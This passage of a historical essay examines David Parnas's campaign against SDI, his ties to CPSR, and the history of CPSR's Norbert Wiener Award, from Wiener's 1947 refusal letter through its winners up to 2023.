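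Parnas wanted activists to talk to people one to one and persuade them to put the arms race above all other issues, voting for candidates of whichever party would change defence policy. His arithmetic optimistically assumes that every conversation wins a convert. He also owed much of his own influence to newspapers and magazines. His criticism applies only partly to CPSR, which invited its opponents to speak and tried to reach colleagues who depended on military funding. CPSR's non-profit status also ruled out the electoral campaign he had in mind.

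Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist active in the Canadian organisation Science for Peace, agreed with Parnas. He wrote that effective peace education depended on personal contact between concerned scientists and the public.

### An ally of CPSR

Nothing in these accounts indicates that Parnas ever belonged to CPSR or formally advised it. Finn and DuPont call him an ally. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the CPSR award among his honours but no CPSR post among his offices. Ordinary membership might not appear in either place, so he could still have been a member.

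Parnas held his formal positions in Canada. Science for Peace reprinted his essay on professional responsibility in a 1988 collection, and he was its president from 1990 to 1993. Three years before becoming president, he had complained that the peace movement talked mostly to itself. From 1991 to 1993 he was also deputy chairman of the Canadian Pugwash Group, part of an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

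### How much difference the campaign made

CPSR grew during the fight over SDI. As the Cold War ended, membership fell from its peak of 3,100 to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. The timing suggests that fear of nuclear war had brought in many members, but CPSR was also short of money, changing leaders, and taking up other causes such as privacy and working conditions. Parnas had warned against measuring progress by the size of a group, and looked instead for changes in election results or government policy.

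By that standard the campaign achieved little. Ornstein recalled that public debates, many of them arranged by CPSR, brought the issue to national prominence, and he liked to think that CPSR had helped to limit the project. But he thought the project's cost and repeated experimental failures had probably proved "far more effective than our meager efforts." As a founder of CPSR he had reason to claim more, which makes his estimate easier to believe. CPSR's influence is also hard to separate from that of Parnas, whose essays had appeared in Dutch, Japanese, German, Hebrew and Swedish by early 1987.

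CPSR could point to a clearer success in its work on the FBI's national crime database. In 1988 it reported on the FBI's plans for the database, which included a proposal to track the movements of people who had not been charged with a crime. The FBI dropped that proposal, and Eric Roberts, who later became CPSR's president, recalled that the report received public credit for the decision. Ornstein did not credit CPSR with any comparable decision on SDI, and when he published his memoir in 2002, another US president was pressing ahead with missile defence.

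## The first Norbert Wiener Award and what it honoured

In 1987, while still campaigning against SDI, CPSR created a prize for social and professional responsibility and gave the first one to Parnas. It named the prize after Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Forty years earlier, Wiener had publicly refused to help an engineer who was working on missiles.

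### Wiener's refusal

Wiener himself did military research during the Second World War, developing a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to IEEE SSIT's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls all of cybernetics a by-product of that war. Less than two years after the war ended, a research scientist at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of an out-of-print paper he had written for the government's National Defense Research Committee. The scientist wanted it for a project on controlled missiles.

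Wiener (1947) refused a request for information in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter that the Atlantic Monthly published that January. Scholars had always given information to anyone who seriously wanted it, but he thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act." In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home.

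Wiener admitted that his refusal would not stop anyone. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and the company could ask for it there, so he could "only protest pro forma." He was glad that the paper was hard to get, because this let him raise the moral issue. More substantively, he said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists." He also drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

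When CPSR explained the award's name in a 2008 press release, it cited Wiener's contribution to modern computing and his books for general readers, which were among the first to open a public discussion of what computers could do. CPSR did not mention his letter of refusal. The refusal may well have mattered more to CPSR in 1987, when it was fighting a missile-defence programme, but that is a guess.

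### How far Parnas resembled Wiener

Like Wiener, Parnas had done military work before refusing it, and he made a small private refusal public. Neither man could stop the work alone. The aircraft company could get Wiener's paper elsewhere, and Parnas told SDIO that it would easily find experts who disagreed with him.

Their reasons were very different, though. Wiener expected missiles to work and objected to how people would use them, while Parnas resigned because he thought nobody could trust SDI to work. Wiener also withheld information, whereas Parnas shared it, beginning with the essays he sent to the office he was leaving.

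Wiener's main complaint about guided missiles doesn't apply to SDI either. He condemned them partly because they protected nobody, whereas Reagan had promised that SDI would protect people. Somebody who accepted Wiener's complaint and believed SDI would work could have joined the SDIO panel with a clear conscience, though Wiener's distrust of "the military mind" might have made them hesitate.

By January 1987 Parnas had moved closer to Wiener's position. He told Peace Magazine that the claims made for SDI were so ridiculous that they had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself," and he now expected the US military to misuse even reasonable weapons. But he also agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons could, in some circumstances, leave the world in the hands of its worst enemies, a possibility Wiener did not consider in his letter.

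A passage from Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* fits Parnas better than the letter does. In it, Wiener warned that officials can subvert a loyalty to humanity "by a skillful distribution of official sugar plums," a line Neumann (1997) quoted in *Notes for remarks on receiving the CPSR Norbert Wiener Award*. Parnas had made much the same complaint about the scientists who told him that SDI was good for their laboratories.

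### The presentation

CPSR almost certainly presented the first award at MIT, where Parnas had debated SDI in 1985. *Versions of the Tasks Set*, a book chapter, reproduces the start of a speech in which the speaker announces "a new tradition for CPSR" and the first presentation of the award. The speaker says it is especially fitting to begin at MIT, Wiener's intellectual home for more than forty years.

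The speaker does not name Parnas in these opening lines, but he was the first winner, so the occasion must have been his award. The ceremony probably took place late in 1987, since Parnas lists the award under that year in his curriculum vitae and a Canadian bulletin reported in February 1988 that he had received it "this year." The exact day, the presenter, the citation and anything Parnas said in reply remain unknown. CPSR's newsletter from that winter would be the best place to look.

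### What the resignation cost Parnas

Roulston, Balch and colleagues (1988) reported the award's two aims in *Letters*, a page of readers' letters and chapter news in the Canadian bulletin published by Science for Peace. CPSR wanted to recognise "extraordinary and exemplary practice of the highest standards of social responsibility" in computing, and to honour people who had made "a significant personal sacrifice" to protect the public, reduce risk and uphold professional standards.

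This is a second-hand account from CPSR, which had a stake in the matter because Parnas sat on its national board and was one of its regional directors. The editors may have copied or paraphrased CPSR's wording.

Parnas clearly fits the first aim because he told a client something it did not want to hear, gave his reasons in writing and then explained them to the public. Even opponents who thought he was wrong about the software could acknowledge that he had done this.

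It is more doubtful that Parnas sacrificed much. He gave up his seat on the panel, which paid $1,000 a day. If members were paid for all seventeen days the panel met that summer, he gave up about $17,000, minus whatever he had already earned. That was good money in 1985, but he also had a professor's salary.

His work for the Navy was worth much more to him. According to his curriculum vitae, he became a consultant to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1972, headed its software engineering research section as a half-time employee from 1979 to 1982, and then worked on its Software Cost Reduction Project. He expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, but said in his January 1987 interview that he had not.

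Parnas's curriculum vitae shows that his role in the Navy project ended in 1986, the year he moved from Victoria to Queen's University in Ontario. It gives no reason, but the interview a few months later makes retaliation unlikely. His standing did not suffer in any obvious way either. In 1986 the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich gave him an honorary doctorate, and Australia's Institution of Engineers made him an "Eminent Lecturer."

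So Parnas lost some fees and risked much more. There is a good argument for counting the risk. When he made his decision in June 1985, he believed he would lose all his military work, and the Navy's later tolerance did not make that decision easier. If CPSR had required actual losses, employers would have influenced who could win, because a professional whose employer behaved decently would not have qualified.

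On the other hand, a sacrifice ordinarily means giving something up, and other critics of military computing gave up more. Finn and DuPont report that some CPSR members lost opportunities in a field that depended heavily on Pentagon money. Parnas later decided against new contracts with the US military, giving up work he had done for about fourteen years. But he no longer wanted that work by then, so this was an odd kind of sacrifice too.

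Taken literally, "a significant personal sacrifice" slightly overstates what Parnas gave up. The award suits him if a sacrifice can include a serious loss that someone knowingly accepts but happens to escape. In 1997, Neumann called Parnas's position on Star Wars an "extraordinary stand" and very important at the time, but did not mention what Parnas had given up.

### Later winners

The second award, in 1988, went to Joseph Weizenbaum, who had argued on Parnas's side at MIT. In 1991 CPSR honoured its founder, Severo Ornstein, together with Laura Gould, whom Neumann thanked as another of the early activists who had inspired him. IEEE SSIT's *Norbert Wiener Award*, the official list of winners, gives no reasons for these choices, but Ornstein and Gould's prize must have been at least partly for building CPSR, a different kind of contribution from Parnas's resignation from a government panel.

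CPSR's interests were also changing. A member who passed on the announcement of its *1990 Annual Meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1990) recalled that the organisation had begun as what another member called "nerds against nukes," but was now working more on civil liberties and less on SDI. The choice of Phil Zimmermann for the award in 1996 fits that change.

Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that lets ordinary people encrypt their email so that only the recipient can read it. He released it for free in the United States in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service suspected that this had broken the law and investigated him for three years before closing the case in January 1996 without an indictment. Evoy (1996), in *Zimmermann gets CPSR's Wiener Award*, wrote that the prize was for "excellence in promoting the responsible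 use of technology."

A winner doesn't have to have made a sacrifice to fit that description, although Zimmermann arguably sacrificed more than Parnas. Both men avoided the worst outcome, but Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation, a considerable hardship even though he was never charged. By the time he won the award, he was also chairman of a company named after the program.

CPSR had probably stopped requiring sacrifice some years before. The 1993 award went to an organisation, the Institute for Global Communications. In 1998 CPSR chose the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and in 1999 it chose the free software and open source movements. Individual members of these groups may have given up a good deal, but it is hard to attribute a personal sacrifice to a whole movement.

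The award was linked to missile defence again in 2001, when CPSR honoured Nira Schwartz, the engineer who had made the allegations against TRW, and the MIT physicist Theodore Postol. The official list gives no reason for this award either, but these two are the later winners closest to Parnas in subject.

Schwartz's charge was narrower than Parnas's. She said that one company had misdescribed how one program performed, which investigators could check against the program and its test results. Parnas had argued that no available test could give people enough confidence in SDI's software, whatever the contractors reported.

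In January 2008, CPSR presented the award to Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, at Stanford's law school during a conference on technology in wartime. CPSR's vice president, Fyodor Vaskovich, praised the encryption methods Schneier had designed but gave more weight to his public work, especially his attacks on "security theater," a phrase he used for showy, expensive government measures that do little to make anyone safer. Parnas had said something similar about SDI, but he is not among the five previous winners named in the press release.

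### The end of CPSR and the move to the IEEE

Doug Schuler announced on 7 May 2013 that CPSR had dissolved. His notice, *CPSR dissolution; Gary Chapman gets CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* (Schuler, 2013), also appeared in RISKS, an online forum on the dangers of computing that Neumann moderated. Neumann remarked that he could not recall running an obituary for an organisation before.

A copy of the announcement, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, describes how CPSR had grown into a "big tent" that took in privacy, workplace issues and community networks, and notes that hundreds or even thousands of other groups now worked on such matters. To Schuler, the age of membership organisations seemed to be over, and he suspected that this was not a good thing. He added that the ethical problems of computerised war remained, and mentioned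 cheap drones in particular.

CPSR gave what it called its final award to Gary Chapman, its first executive director, who had died in 2010. Chapman had been a medic with the Army Special Forces and was especially concerned about computers in warfare. In CPSR's newsletter he had warned that "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" would only produce more disaster. In announcing the award, CPSR also praised his technology column, which more than 200 newspapers and websites carried, and his efforts to bring internet access to poorer residents of Austin, Texas.

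By then the award was for "outstanding contributions for social responsibility in computing technology," which easily fits a career like Chapman's. Under the 1988 criteria, CPSR would have had to explain what he had sacrificed.

The awards continued after former CPSR members helped transfer the prize to the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), part of the engineers' association IEEE. In July 2021 the society gave it to Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, for raising awareness of the harm computing and communication technologies can do to society. The society's president, Clint Andrews, said that Vardi exemplified Wiener's "unrelenting engagement" with the social effects of new technology (Rice University, *Vardi wins award for social and professional responsibility*, 2021).

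Guru Madhavan of the US National Academy of Engineering was the next winner, in October 2023. IEEE SSIT's *Dr. Guru Madhavan Receives Norbert Wiener Award from SSIT* (2023) quotes a citation for leadership and outreach "at the nexus of business, academia and government." As of July 2026, the society listed no later winner.

The award was given every year from 1987 to 2005, but after that only in 2008, 2013, 2021 and 2023, although the society calls it annual. The gaps are probably not clerical omissions, because IEEE SSIT's *Norbert Wiener*, its notice of Vardi's award, calls him the 22nd recipient, which matches the list if each shared award counts once.

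Under the present rules, the award recognises "an exceptional contribution or outstanding career" in the social implications of technology. Only individuals and teams of up to three can win, so a movement would no longer qualify. Parnas would still qualify for his contribution to the public debate over SDI, and the judges would not need to consider what he gave up by resigning.
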